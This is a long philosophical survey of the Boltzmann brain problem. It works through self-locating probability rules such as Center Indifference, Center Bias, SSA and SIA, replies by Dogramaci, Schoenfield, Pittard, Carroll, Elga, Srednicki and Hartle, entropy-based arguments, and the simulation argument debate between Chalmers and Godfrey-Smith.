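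The case for equal probabilities is the same as for any duplicates. All 1,000 beings live in the same universe, so you can't favour one of them for belonging to a simpler theory. Some philosophers would reply that your evidence differs from a lone brain's because yours includes the fact that you have hands. Dogramaci, Schoenfield and Pittard set that reply aside and grant the sceptic that a duplicate brain's evidence is as good as yours.

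### Dogramaci and Schoenfield's reply

Dogramaci and Schoenfield use the ratio form of Bayes' theorem to compare the hypotheses that you are a Boltzmann brain and that you are an ordinary observer. Your posterior odds are your prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which they call the Bayes factor. They assume that you have a good answer to older forms of scepticism, such as Descartes's evil demon, so before you learned any cosmology, you were right to be very confident that you were an ordinary observer. If your prior odds of being a Boltzmann brain were 1 to 100, your evidence would have to be 100 times as likely for a Boltzmann brain as for an ordinary observer just to make the odds even.

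They argue that a Boltzmann brain is less likely than an ordinary observer to have your coherent experience. An ordinary observer's experiences have to fit surroundings that could really exist. A Boltzmann brain could have any of those experiences, but it could also have any of a far larger number of incoherent ones, such as a jumble of colours and noises. We have no reason to think that a random brain is more likely to have some experiences than others, so each one is less probable. The Bayes factor for being a Boltzmann brain is therefore below 1, and your coherent experience is evidence that you are not one.

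This reply doesn't require you to reject the cosmology. Your evidence might support a universe full of Boltzmann brains without making it more likely that you are one, even if living in such a universe would make that more likely. Suppose you learn that a roulette ball landed on 1 or 2. This makes it more likely that the ball landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 would make 3 or 4 more likely. But a ball that landed on 1 or 2 can't have landed on 3 or 4. Dogramaci and Schoenfield think people find the sceptical argument tempting because they assume that if A supports B and B supports C, then A supports C.

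They also consider the view that your evidence is what your experience represents, for example that there is an apple. They argue that this evidence concerns your own surroundings. There is an apple in front of you, whereas nearly every Boltzmann brain has only empty space in front of it. If your evidence were only that there is an apple somewhere, it might seem to favour being a Boltzmann brain, because a universe that produces random brains might well produce an apple somewhere. For comparison, suppose an urn holds three marbles, each red or blue, with at least one of each colour, and you know that other people have already drawn both colours. If you draw a red marble, the probability that two of the three are red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The fact that somebody drew a red marble could not raise it, because you already knew that.

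### A thousand coherent experiences

This inference depends on assumptions about which experiences are possible, although it seems not to need a full account of the possibilities because it compares only two likelihoods. Suppose there are 1,000,000 possible experiences, of which 1,000 are coherent. If ordinary observers are equally likely to have any of the coherent ones, the probability that an ordinary observer has yours is 1/1,000. If Boltzmann brains are equally likely to have any possible experience, the probability that a Boltzmann brain has yours is 1/1,000,000. The Bayes factor for being a Boltzmann brain rather than an ordinary observer is then 1/1,000.

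Nobody has shown that these equal weights are the right measure over possible experiences. Dogramaci and Schoenfield say only that we have no reason to suppose the weights are unequal. Norton would object that having no reason to favour any of the possibilities doesn't make them equally probable. Physics also gives some reason to expect unequal weights, because the smallest fluctuations are by far the most common, so most Boltzmann brains would be as simple as a brain can be. This doesn't settle what such a brain would experience, if anything.

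Other weights give other results:

| Assumption | Your experience, if ordinary | Your experience, if a Boltzmann brain | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000 |
| Half of Boltzmann brains have coherent experiences | 1/1,000 | 1/2,000 | 1/2 |
| Equal weights for Boltzmann brains, but one ordinary observer in a billion has your experience | 1/1,000,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 |

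The argument works under a weaker assumption than equal weights. If coherent Boltzmann brains have each coherent experience in the same proportion as ordinary observers do, the Bayes factor is the fraction of Boltzmann brains that are coherent, which can't be more than 1. The argument fails only if ordinary observers would hardly ever have your experience. As Pittard's argument will show, that could happen if your experience is of reading overwhelming evidence for Boltzmann brains.

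The prior is a greater difficulty. Suppose a universe has one ordinary observer for each of the 1,000 coherent experiences and 999 Boltzmann brains for each of the 1,000,000 experiences. As in Pittard's example, 999 of the 1,000 beings with your experience are Boltzmann brains. The whole universe contains 1,000 ordinary observers and 999 million Boltzmann brains. If you give each of them the same prior probability of being you, your prior odds of being a Boltzmann brain are 999,000 to 1. Multiplying by the Bayes factor of 1/1,000 leaves odds of 999 to 1, as the sceptic said.

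So the sceptic can accept everything Dogramaci and Schoenfield say about coherent experience. Their reply works only if you remain confident that you are ordinary even supposing you live in a universe full of Boltzmann brains, and Center Indifference rules that out. You can accept Center Indifference and still start with a low probability of being a Boltzmann brain, but only if you also give a low probability to such universes. If you became confident that you live in one, you would also have to become confident that you are one of its Boltzmann brains.

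### Their arguments against Center Indifference

Dogramaci and Schoenfield knew they had to reject Center Indifference, and they gave several arguments that it has absurd consequences. The main argument concerns the hypothesis that the vast majority of minds with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. They showed that, given one further premise, Center Indifference keeps the probability of this hypothesis below 1/2 even supposing that you are an ordinary observer. This would be absurd, because if your eyes are reliable, you should be able to look around and discover what most minds are like.

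The further premise was that if you are a Boltzmann brain, your evidence is random, so it has no bearing on this hypothesis, which therefore stays improbable. Pittard shows that the premise is false, because the hypothesis is about minds with one particular body of evidence, not minds in general. Suppose your evidence includes a memory of tossing 100 fair coins and getting 100 tails. An ordinary observer who tosses 100 coins has about a 1 in 10^30 chance of getting that result. But a Boltzmann brain that seems to remember tossing 100 coins is as likely to remember 100 tails as any other number. Boltzmann brains will therefore make up nearly all the minds with that memory, even if they are only a tenth of the minds with coherent experiences.

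The same applies to the evidence that Dogramaci and Schoenfield had in mind. Pittard imagines a machine that tests 1,000 brains, chosen at random from all those with coherent experiences, and displays how many are Boltzmann brains. Suppose ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains by 1,000 to 1 among the brains it chooses from. The probability that the machine correctly displays "1,000" is then less than 1 in 10^3,000. But a Boltzmann brain that hallucinates the display will see "1,000" about one time in 1,001. So anyone who sees that number is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain, even though Boltzmann brains are rare.

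Dogramaci and Schoenfield have accepted this criticism. In an August 2026 draft, *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues say that Pittard and another philosopher, Hughes, have convinced them that two of the earlier arguments rest on questionable assumptions. The remaining argument shows only that Center Indifference has the kind of sceptical consequence they already expected. The calculation about coherent experience still stands, but it no longer comes with an independent reason to reject Center Indifference.

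### Cognitive instability

Carroll accepts that you should reason as if you could be any of the observers with your data, but he rejects cosmologies in which most of those observers are Boltzmann brains. If you were a Boltzmann brain, your knowledge of physics would be as random as your other memories, so you would have no reason to trust the physics that led you to think you were one. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, meaning that if it were true, you would have no good reason to believe it. He argues that we should give these theories a prior of zero, or very close to it.

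In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017), the physicist Don Page argues that ordinary Bayesian updating already gives a very low probability to theories on which most observations belong to Boltzmann brains. Page is disturbed by the idea that a Bayesian would need a special principle to reject them.

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, goes further by arguing that the instability is an illusion. In his example, you take a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin. You then read on the label that the drug is Labelscramble, which makes people hallucinate random descriptions of drugs on pill bottles. If you believe the label, you must also believe that you took a drug that makes labels untrustworthy. But if you don't believe you took the drug, you have no reason to distrust the label, so neither belief seems stable.

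Your conclusion should depend on the likelihoods. Suppose you were certain beforehand that only Labelscramble could make you misread a label, and that the bottle was correctly labelled. You should then be certain that you took the drug, because you could not have had this experience otherwise. You are relying on the experience being much more likely if you had taken the drug, not on your ability to read labels.

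Suppose you had considered many other things that might have gone wrong, such as another drug, failing eyesight or a printing error, and each was about as likely to make you see those words. You should conclude that something has gone wrong, but not be confident about what. Finally, suppose Labelscramble instead makes people see 100 random characters, while misprinted labels always describe a real drug. A readable label is then strong evidence that you did not take Labelscramble, just as coherent experience is evidence that you are not a Boltzmann brain. None of these conclusions undermines itself.

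Elga applies this to cosmology. If Center Indifference is false, you can believe that you are an ordinary human in a large universe. If it is true, you have to compare being a human in a small universe without Boltzmann brains with being a Boltzmann brain in a large one. Coherent experience favours the small universe, possibly by enough to outweigh the astronomical evidence for a large one. This convincingly answers the charge of instability, since evidence can give you good reason to think your faculties are failing.

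However, Elga says the model assumes a rule similar to SSA and that a fuller treatment would try others. The choice of rule matters greatly in the example with 1,000 coherent experiences. Suppose the small universe contains only the 1,000 ordinary observers, the large one adds the 999 million Boltzmann brains, and the two are equally likely before you consider your experience. We can ignore astronomical evidence and accept Center Indifference.

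| Rule | Odds of large to small | Probability that you are a Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with everyone in the class | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| SSA, with only your duplicates in the class | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| SSA and SIA together | 1,000 to 1 | 99.8% |

The coherence of your experience helps only if your reference class includes Boltzmann brains with incoherent experiences. Under SIA, only the number of beings with your experience matters, which is one in the small universe and 1,000 in the large one. Carroll notes that SIA would remove the usual objection to cosmologies dominated by Boltzmann brains, but he rejects SIA because of the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. Anyone who adopts SIA to escape the Doomsday argument faces the Boltzmann brain problem in its strongest form.

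### The evidence itself might be misleading

Dogramaci and Schoenfield treat being a Boltzmann brain and being an ordinary observer as the only serious possibilities. Pittard agrees that you shouldn't believe you are a Boltzmann brain. Your only reason to believe it would be what cosmologists have said, which a Boltzmann brain wouldn't know. But Pittard thinks the sceptic has a better argument.

Suppose you seem to remember many reports that cosmologists agree their best models predict that the vast majority of minds like yours are Boltzmann brains. There are three possible explanations. The prediction might be true. The cosmologists might agree but be wrong. Or there might be no such agreement, and you are dreaming, living in a simulation or the victim of an elaborate conspiracy. Under Center Indifference, you can't accept the prediction and still trust your memory. If you want to keep trusting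 your memory and senses, you have to conclude that the cosmologists are wrong.

This becomes harder as their evidence improves. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that evidence this strong had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misleading scientists, and that there was a 1 in a billion chance that your memories came from a dream or deception. It would then be 100,000 times as likely that the scientists were wrong as that you were dreaming or deceived. But if their evidence became as strong as the evidence for other galaxies, the chance of their being misled might be 1 in a trillion. It would then be 1,000 times as likely that you were dreaming or deceived.

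Pittard makes this plausible with another story about coins. You collect 100 coins from fountains, shops and the back of your sofa, take them into the woods and toss each one once, and they all land tails. You would have good reason to wonder whether you were dreaming, no matter how confident you were that morning that you were awake.

The philosopher David Wallace argues that if we give sceptical scenarios low priors, they will stay improbable after we see the evidence. Pittard answers that this doesn't follow when the evidence was very improbable. In the example with galaxies, deception had a prior of one in a billion but still became the best explanation.

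The catch-all leaves this same gap in any comparison of two hypotheses. The comparison can show that you are probably not a Boltzmann brain, but not that you are probably an ordinary observer, because some other kind of deception might explain your experience better than either. The same ignorance limits Pittard's argument, since nobody knows how often dreams or simulations contain a detailed consensus about cosmology. His argument shows that scientific evidence could in principle lead to scepticism, but not how strong the evidence would have to be. Pittard admits that the present evidence is too weak to create much pressure towards scepticism.

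You could also avoid this conclusion by denying that a brain's experience depends only on its internal state, since your physical duplicates might then not share your experience. Otherwise, the only way to avoid it is to reject Center Indifference.

### Choosing the weights

In *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle (2009), who proposed testing reference classes against observations, also let scientists choose and test the weights over duplicates. They call these weights a xerographic distribution, as if the duplicates were photocopies. If a theory implies that there are *N* copies of all our data, the distribution assigns each copy a probability of being us, and these probabilities sum to 1.

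Even a complete physical theory can't supply the distribution, because it describes what will happen to every copy without specifying which copy we are. We need both a theory and a distribution to predict what we will see next. Srednicki and Hartle therefore assign priors to theory-distribution pairs and compare the pairs by how well they predict what we observe.

Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, apply this to a theory that predicts one ordinary observer with our data and many Boltzmann brains. If there are 999 Boltzmann brains and we weight all 1,000 observers equally, there is a 99.9% chance that our experience is about to dissolve into disorder. If we give all the weight to the ordinary observer, we should expect our experience to continue normally. When we wait a few seconds and nothing strange happens, this favours giving all the weight to the ordinary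 observer over equal weights by about 1,000 to 1.

Many cosmologists would keep the equal weights and discard the theory. But in *Are We Typical?* (2007), Hartle and Srednicki had already argued that a theory isn't wrong just because it predicts that we are atypical. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) also points out that this method lets us keep the theory and drop the assumption that we are typical. Srednicki and Hartle describe giving Boltzmann brains zero weight as a working assumption, and say that all of science implicitly assumes our memories and records are accurate.

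*Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) objects that Srednicki and Hartle's earlier refusal to assume typicality would put an end to experimental science. Without that assumption, building a second laboratory to check the first would make both less conclusive. The same difficulty with large universes led Bostrom to SSA. Srednicki and Hartle answer the objection with the xerographic distribution. They assume that our laboratory is typical of laboratories doing the same experiment, because we know of no relevant difference between them, and that we are atypical only where Boltzmann brains are concerned.

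Carroll's objections are more serious. The weights depend on whether an observer's memories are accurate, which the observer can't check, so giving Boltzmann brains zero weight looks like choosing the answer we prefer. Waiting a few seconds doesn't help either, because in a universe dominated by random fluctuations, nearly everyone who seems to remember waiting a few seconds has only just come into existence. Carroll seems to be right about this test, since it relies on our memory of having made a prediction and seen it succeed, and whether we can trust our memory is what is in dispute. But this shows only that we can't settle the matter by observation, not that equal weights are correct. Srednicki and Hartle come close to admitting this when they ask how we know that we are not Boltzmann brains and answer that we don't.

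### Bias against deceived centers

The August 2026 draft develops a more precise version of unequal weights, called Center Bias. It gives a deceived center a lower prior than an undeceived center in the same world. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much lower. With a factor of 0.1, the deceived center gets a tenth of the undeceived center's prior.

Dogramaci and colleagues give a reason for this bias. Many replies to traditional scepticism justify trusting yourself but not everyone else. For example, you might have to trust your own faculties in order to investigate anything at all, but that is no reason to think that other minds aren't deceived. Under Center Indifference, you can't treat yourself differently from them. Suppose engineers are about to perfect a way to keep brains in vats and feed them false experiences. If you accept Center Indifference and want to stay confident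 that you are not in a vat, you have to expect that the technology will fail or that humanity will end first.

Unfortunately, the bias also arises in cases involving coin tosses. On Monday, a person sees a green room and is not deceived about its colour. That person dies in the evening, and then a fair coin is tossed. On Tuesday, a second person sees a room that looks green. If the coin landed tails, the room is green. If it landed heads, the room is white and only looks green because of the lighting. These are the only two people who ever exist.

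Tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday each get a weight of 1, because neither person is deceived if the coin lands tails. Heads-and-Monday also gets 1, as in the thirder's argument, because the coin hasn't been tossed yet on Monday. With a discount of 0.1, heads-and-Tuesday gets 0.1. The prior probability of heads is (1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.1 + 1 + 1) = 1.1/3.1, or about 0.355. A fair coin is more likely to land tails simply because somebody would be deceived if it landed heads. Unlike in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where the number of awakenings depends on the coin, there are two people here either way, so heads would get 1/2 without the discount.

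Dogramaci and colleagues consider two ways to restore the coin's prior to 1/2. One adapts SIA by adding the possibility that you don't exist. The other adapts SSA by giving each result half the probability and dividing that half among the people who would exist if the coin landed that way.

| Version | Heads & Monday | Heads & Tuesday | Tails & Monday | Tails & Tuesday | Heads & you don't exist | Heads, given that you exist | Heads, given that it is Monday |
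|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA with bias | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.355 | 0.5 |
| SSA with bias | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.645 |

Under SIA, the probability of heads falls back to 0.355 as soon as you take account of your existence. Under SSA, a person who knows that it is Monday must give heads a probability of 0.645, although the coin is fair and still untossed. Thirders and halfers face much the same choice.

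Center Bias also causes trouble when nobody loses their memory and the number of observers is fixed. Suppose your eyes are closed and you are certain that you will see a red wall when you open them. You think there is a 1% chance that the wall is white and that trick lighting makes it look red. You open your eyes and see red. If the lighting is a trick, you are now deceived, so the discount applies and the probability of a trick falls to about 0.1%. Opening your eyes has therefore made you more confident that the lighting is normal, even though you saw what you were certain you would see.

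We might avoid this by saying that people who will be deceived later should count for less even while their eyes are closed. Dogramaci and colleagues show that this again leads to the wrong probabilities for future coin tosses. We might also exclude tricks of the light from the kinds of deception that matter, but it is hard to say which kinds do. If you deliberately shine a red light on a white wall, your experience misrepresents its colour, but you aren't fooled. We could say that a person is deceived when the beliefs that are rational for them are badly wrong, but this would be circular, because Center Bias is supposed to tell us which beliefs are rational. The draft mentions, but doesn't recommend, a cruder rule that favours centers early in the universe's history.

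A discount of 0.1 is also far too weak to solve the original problem. In Pittard's example, 999 discounted Boltzmann brains count as much as 99.9 ordinary observers, so you would still have a 99% chance of being one of them. Bringing this down to 1% would take a discount of about 1 in 100,000. In Carroll's long-lived universe, it would take one of roughly e^(−10^122). The right discount would therefore depend on how many Boltzmann brains there are, and it seems strange that your trust in your own senses should depend on that.

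A discount of zero would work for any finite number of Boltzmann brains, provided there is at least one ordinary observer. But if it applied to every deceived center, no experience could persuade you that you were deceived. Dogramaci and Schoenfield mention an example from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, in which a message scrolls across your field of vision saying that you are in the Matrix and that rescuers are trying to get you out. If you gave every deceived center a discount of zero, you would have to ignore the message.

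## Does physics by itself fix how probable an experience is?

Pittard's example of 999 Boltzmann brains and one ordinary observer assumes that we can work out from physics how common such brains are, and that each of them has your experience. We can't establish either from physics alone. The laws of physics describe how one state of the universe leads to another, so to calculate what probably happened in the past, we also need facts about the universe at particular times. Even a complete physical description of a brain doesn't establish whether that brain is conscious.

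### A process with no preferred direction

Ice melts in a warm drink, but a lukewarm drink doesn't turn back into a warm one with ice in it. This illustrates the second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of a closed system typically doesn't decrease. Eddy Keming Chen's *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) points out that the basic laws of motion are symmetric in time, so they can't explain by themselves why entropy increases towards the future and not towards the past. The standard explanation adds the past hypothesis, that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Boltzmann suggested this but seems to have preferred his fluctuation hypothesis, that our part of the universe is a large fluctuation away from equilibrium (the state of highest entropy).

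The past hypothesis requires the universe to have begun in a very orderly state. Saad's *Lessons from the Void* cites an estimate that only 1 part in 10^(10^123) of the possible states is orderly enough. The fluctuation hypothesis doesn't need such a special beginning, but it leads to Boltzmann brains.

Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, treat the entropy of the universe as a random process that behaves the same way in both directions of time. If *S*(*t*) is the entropy at time *t*, and *k* is any length of time, then

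P(*S*(*t* + *k*) = *a* | *S*(*t*) = *b*) = P(*S*(*t* − *k*) = *a* | *S*(*t*) = *b*)

If the entropy is *b* now, it is as likely to have been *a* an hour ago as it is to be *a* an hour from now. These probabilities are the same at every date. If the entropy is far below its maximum at some moment, we should expect it to be higher both before and after.

To work out a probable history from this rule, we have to add at least one time at which we know the entropy. The rule doesn't tell us which time to choose. Wolpert and colleagues show that three hypotheses about the universe use the same rule and differ only in the time they add:

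| Hypothesis | When entropy had a known low value | Expected history |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann brain hypothesis | Now | Entropy fell until now and will rise from now on |
| 1000 CE hypothesis | The year 1000 | Entropy fell until the year 1000 and has risen since |
| Past hypothesis | The Big Bang, or shortly after | Entropy has risen ever since |

The past hypothesis implies that the second law has held since the Big Bang. Under the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, the law holds only from now on, so our memories and records would have formed by chance. Here, "Boltzmann brain hypothesis" refers to a claim about the history of the universe's entropy, not about how many brains form in it.

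### Ten balls in two urns

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of time. Ten balls lie in two urns. At each step, someone picks one of the ten at random and moves it to the other urn. This has gone on long enough for the balls to reach equilibrium, and the left urn now holds nine. An uneven split has low entropy, because there is one way to have all ten balls on the left and ten ways to have nine, but 252 ways to have five.

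One step ago there were either ten balls on the left or eight. In equilibrium, ten on the left has a probability of 1/1,024 and always leads to nine. Eight on the left has a probability of 45/1,024 and leads to nine two times in ten, when the person picks one of the two balls on the right. The odds are therefore 1 to 45 × 0.2, or 1 to 9, so the probability that the previous state was more ordered is 0.10. The next state also has a 0.10 chance of being more ordered. The present therefore has a 0.81 chance of being more ordered than both the step before and the step after, which makes this a small-scale version of the Boltzmann brain hypothesis.

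Now suppose we also know that all ten balls were on the left three steps ago. Two steps ago there must have been nine. Before we account for the present state, one step ago there were ten with probability 0.1 or eight with probability 0.9. Ten always leads to nine, and eight leads to nine with probability 0.2. The probability that the previous state was more ordered is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.36.

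The average number of balls on the left shows the whole pattern:

| What we know | Three steps ago | Two steps ago | One step ago | Now | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine on the left now | 7.05 | 7.56 | 8.20 | 9 | 8.20 |
| Ten on the left three steps ago | 10 | 9 | 8.20 | 7.56 | 7.05 |
| Both | 10 | 9 | 8.71 | 9 | 8.20 |

The person moves the balls the same way in every row. In the first row, order peaks in the present. In the second, it declines steadily, as we would expect from the past hypothesis and the second law. In the third, it declines at first but rises again just before the present.

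That late rise occurs because nine balls on the left is a more ordered state than we would expect three steps after starting with ten. Suppose there were now seven on the left, close to the expected 7.56. If we knew only that, the probability that the previous state was more ordered would be 0.3. If we also knew that we started with ten, that probability would be 1, because the only way to get from ten to seven in three steps is to move a ball from left to right every time.

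### Which facts should we add?

Wolpert and colleagues apply the standard Bayesian rule of using all the evidence you have and nothing else. For entropy, this means including its value at every time for which you have strong reason to believe a particular value. We have evidence about the entropy of the universe now, and cosmologists have evidence that it was much lower around the time of the Big Bang. The Boltzmann brain hypothesis leaves out the early value, and the past hypothesis leaves out the present one. They conclude that the two hypotheses are equally legitimate or illegitimate. If anything, they think the past hypothesis is worse, because we infer the entropy of the early universe through a long chain of reasoning.

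If we include both times, we can rule out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, at least for some values of the entropy. But we may also have to give up the simplest version of the second law, because for some values entropy would have been falling shortly before the present, as in the last row of the table. This needn't involve false memories or faked starlight, and entropy would still increase from now on, so no future experiment would reveal it. Wolpert and colleagues don't determine whether our universe is like the example with nine balls or the one with seven. We have reason to doubt the second law only if the universe is now more orderly than its early state would lead us to expect.

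Adding the Big Bang has a more basic problem. All our evidence about it exists now, in telescope images, notebooks and memories, and we have to assume that these accurately record the past. That assumption seems to depend on the second law. For example, footprints on a beach are evidence of a walker only because smooth sand doesn't form footprints by chance. So we rely on the second law to trust the records that are our evidence for it. Wolpert and colleagues point out that circular reasoning of this kind can't establish a conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. We have to start with a prior on which our records are probably reliable.

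A believer in the Boltzmann brain hypothesis needs that prior too, which is the basis of Carroll's charge of cognitive instability. But Wolpert and colleagues argue that this charge defeats only one argument for the hypothesis, not the hypothesis itself. To make the point, they invented the 1000 CE hypothesis, which says that entropy was at its lowest in the year 1000. Physicists who accept it can still trust all their experiments, because they did them long afterwards. The hypothesis is therefore cognitively stable, yet it implies that Roman ruins and dinosaur bones formed by chance.

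They conclude that the usual argument doesn't establish the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the usual criticisms don't refute it. They add that before astronomers discovered evidence of the Big Bang, scientists should have considered the hypothesis just as probable as the second law. This seems too strong. A chemist in 1850 who trusted her notebook knew about many earlier states with lower entropy, such as the ice she had put in a beaker that morning. She could have rejected the idea that entropy was at its lowest in the present by following the rule that we should use all our evidence. But she couldn't have ruled out a chance fluctuation just before her earliest reliable record.

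### From physical states to experiences

Suppose we have settled what to add, so that we know how likely each physical state is. To get the probability of an experience *E* on a theory *T*, we still need to know which states produce it:

P(*E* | *T*) = Σ P(*s* | *T*) × P(*E* | *s*)

The sum runs over every physical state *s* you might be in. The first factor is the probability that you are in state *s* if the theory is true, which already depends on how we choose and weight the observers you might be. The second is the probability that something in state *s* has the experience *E*. Physicists can calculate how often a fluctuation produces a given arrangement of neurons, but their equations don't give a value for the second factor.

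Dogramaci and Schoenfield need such values for their argument because they assume that few random brains have coherent experiences. Saad shows that the proportion of random brains with coherent experiences depends on how many of the possible experiences are coherent, whether some experiences correspond to more brain states than others, and whether fluctuations produce some brain states more often than others. In the example with 1,000 coherent experiences out of 1,000,000, suppose fluctuations produce all brain states equally often, but each coherent experience corresponds to 1,000 times as many brain states as each incoherent one. About half of all random brains would then have coherent experiences, so your coherent experience would favour your being an ordinary observer by only about 2 to 1, instead of 1,000 to 1.

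### Boltzmann brains without experiences

The argument that you are probably a Boltzmann brain also assumes that such brains are conscious. Phenomenal internalism, a popular but disputed view, holds that in worlds with our laws of nature, a brain's internal physical state determines its experience. If this is true, any Boltzmann brain in the same internal state as yours is conscious. Phenomenal externalism holds that two brains in the same internal state can have different experiences because of differences outside them. Saad uses a strong version of externalism, which he calls Zombified Brains. On this view, Boltzmann brains have no experiences because consciousness requires something outside the brain that they all lack.

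If Zombified Brains is true, you can accept a cosmology full of Boltzmann brains and reason that, since you are conscious, you aren't one of them. Center Indifference is then harmless, because none of those brains has your evidence. Your coherent experience is no longer surprising either, since random brains have no experiences, coherent or incoherent.

Saad supports the view with a puzzle about what a Boltzmann brain would experience. Suppose one forms in exactly the state your brain is in when you see a blue triangle. Its state doesn't produce any behaviour suited to blue triangles, the brain has never perceived one, and it doesn't belong to a community whose members normally get into this state when they see one. It is hard to say what would make its experience one of a blue triangle rather than something else. According to a tracking theory of experience, you see a blue triangle because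 your brain is in a state that plays the right role in your thinking and would vary with the presence of blue triangles under the best conditions. A Boltzmann brain's state isn't connected to anything in this way, so the theory implies that it experiences nothing.

The tracking theory gives externalism some support that doesn't depend on cosmology, but it doesn't solve the problem. Larger fluctuations can produce Boltzmann creatures, which have working bodies and a patch of ordinary surroundings. A creature in a patch two metres across would probably still be unconscious, but one in a larger patch might perceive real objects well enough to count as tracking them. We could require that the creature's perception evolved to track those objects, which might take a patch the size of a planet with millions of years of history. These creatures would know much about their own planet, but their astronomical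 data would be untrustworthy. If most observers were like that, you would have reason to doubt the astronomy that led you to believe in them.

Saad therefore proposes a more radical theory, on which your experiences depend on the state of the entire universe. Every possible way of assigning experiences to physical systems can be ranked by how simple it is and how much knowledge it would give to conscious beings. Saad suggests that the highest-ranking assignment is the true one. An assignment that made vast numbers of Boltzmann creatures conscious would rank badly, because those creatures would be wrong about nearly everything. Some people find it bizarre that experience could depend on distant galaxies, and Saad replies that some laws of physics also apply to the state of the universe as a whole.

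This theory removes the threat only by supposing a law of nature that happens to protect us. Saad admits that the law itself needs explaining, as part of a wider puzzle about why experience fits the world. A multiverse in which such laws vary wouldn't help, because most observers would live where the law didn't protect them. Saad considers a designer or a deeper law that favours valuable outcomes as possible explanations, and fairly argues that physical theories designed to keep Boltzmann brains from forming often need equally convenient assumptions. But the proposal, like Srednicki and Hartle's decision to give Boltzmann brains zero weight, is attractive mainly because it lets us trust our observations. Saad also acknowledges that neuroscientists have found correlations between the structure of experience and that of brain activity, which arguably support internalism.

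Even someone half convinced by Saad has a problem. Suppose you know that the universe contains one ordinary observer and 999 Boltzmann brains in your brain state, and you think it equally likely that all the Boltzmann brains share your experience and that none do. If you accept Center Indifference and don't treat your existence as evidence, the probability that you are a Boltzmann brain is 0.5 × 0.999, or just under 50%.

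### The simulation argument

The same uncertainty about consciousness affects an argument that involves engineering instead of random fluctuations. In 2003 Bostrom argued that future civilisations might run detailed computer simulations of people like their ancestors, and that simulated people might come to outnumber unsimulated ones. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to run such simulations, and *N* the average number of simulated histories that each of them runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of people who are simulated is

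*fN* / (*fN* + 1)

Suppose only one civilisation in 100,000 runs these simulations, but each runs a billion. Then *fN* is 10,000, and 99.99% of people are simulated. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run many simulations, almost none choose to, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Applying this fraction to you requires two further assumptions. The first is substrate independence, the idea that a mind doesn't have to run on biological neurons, so a computer carrying out the right processes would be conscious. The second is a principle of indifference, under which your probability of being simulated should equal the fraction of people who are. This principle is broader than Center Indifference, because Bostrom applies it even to people with different experiences, as long as you have no evidence about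 which of them are simulated.

The philosopher David Chalmers makes the first assumption explicit. In *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his book, he argues that we are probably simulated beings ("sims") unless there is a "sim blocker", which is anything that prevents simulated humanlike beings from greatly outnumbering unsimulated ones. A humanlike being is roughly one with the same sorts of conscious experiences as ours. Possible sim blockers include a lack of computing power, a decision not to create conscious simulations, and the impossibility of conscious simulations.

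In the book, Chalmers estimated a probability of "at least 25 percent or so" that we are living in a simulation. You would get the same figure if you gave even odds that conscious simulations are possible and even odds that, if they are, civilisations create enormous numbers of them. He doesn't treat the number as precise, and in an interview with Nautilus, *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, he says it is hard to put a probability on the idea.

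### Godfrey-Smith's objections

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks 25% is much too high. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), he first asks why anyone would want to create so many simulated people. Scientists might find simulations useful, but it isn't obvious why they would need to simulate whole lives in every detail, and doing it for fun would be sadistic given how much people suffer. The simulation argument is meant to show that our ordinary picture of the world gives us reason to doubt that picture, and it is much weaker if it depends on a step such as "who knows why they would do it?" In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024), Chalmers replies that people already use simulations for science, engineering and prediction. If simulating a universe took few resources, scientists could learn a great deal by running many with different laws.

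Godfrey-Smith also doubts substrate independence, which he regards as a matter of degree. He thinks experience probably depends on two interacting brain processes: the firing of individual neurons and slower electrical oscillations across large groups of them. A neuron that fires at a slightly different moment may take part in the activity of a different group. A computer could calculate how the oscillations change by writing numbers to different places in its memory, but those numbers would only represent the oscillations. He suspects that a system would need something physically similar to the oscillations to produce experience.

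Chalmers has argued that experience would survive if surgeons gradually replaced your neurons with artificial parts that did the same job, because your experience is unlikely to fade while you go on behaving normally. Godfrey-Smith objects that the new parts would never do exactly the same job. They would change the timing of your brain's activity and of your movements, at first by perhaps a millisecond, and your experience might change as well. Chalmers replies that brains are noisy and can't rely on perfect timing, so a simulation has to be accurate only to within that noise. He also argues that the parts of a computer affect one another, so a simulation can reproduce the pattern of the brain's oscillations and not just describe it.

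The point about noise seems a good answer to the demand for perfect timing. But it doesn't show that the pattern matters, rather than the moving ions that produce it in a brain. Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith could agree on every physical fact about a brain and a computer and still disagree about whether the computer was conscious.

Doubts about substrate independence are also a reason to expect fewer simulated people. If consciousness requires living tissue, the simulators must grow and feed a brain for each person, as in the film *The Matrix*. Godfrey-Smith expects this to be too expensive to do on a large scale. The number of simulated people therefore isn't independent of the chance that software can be conscious, because only conscious software would be cheap enough to run in enormous numbers.

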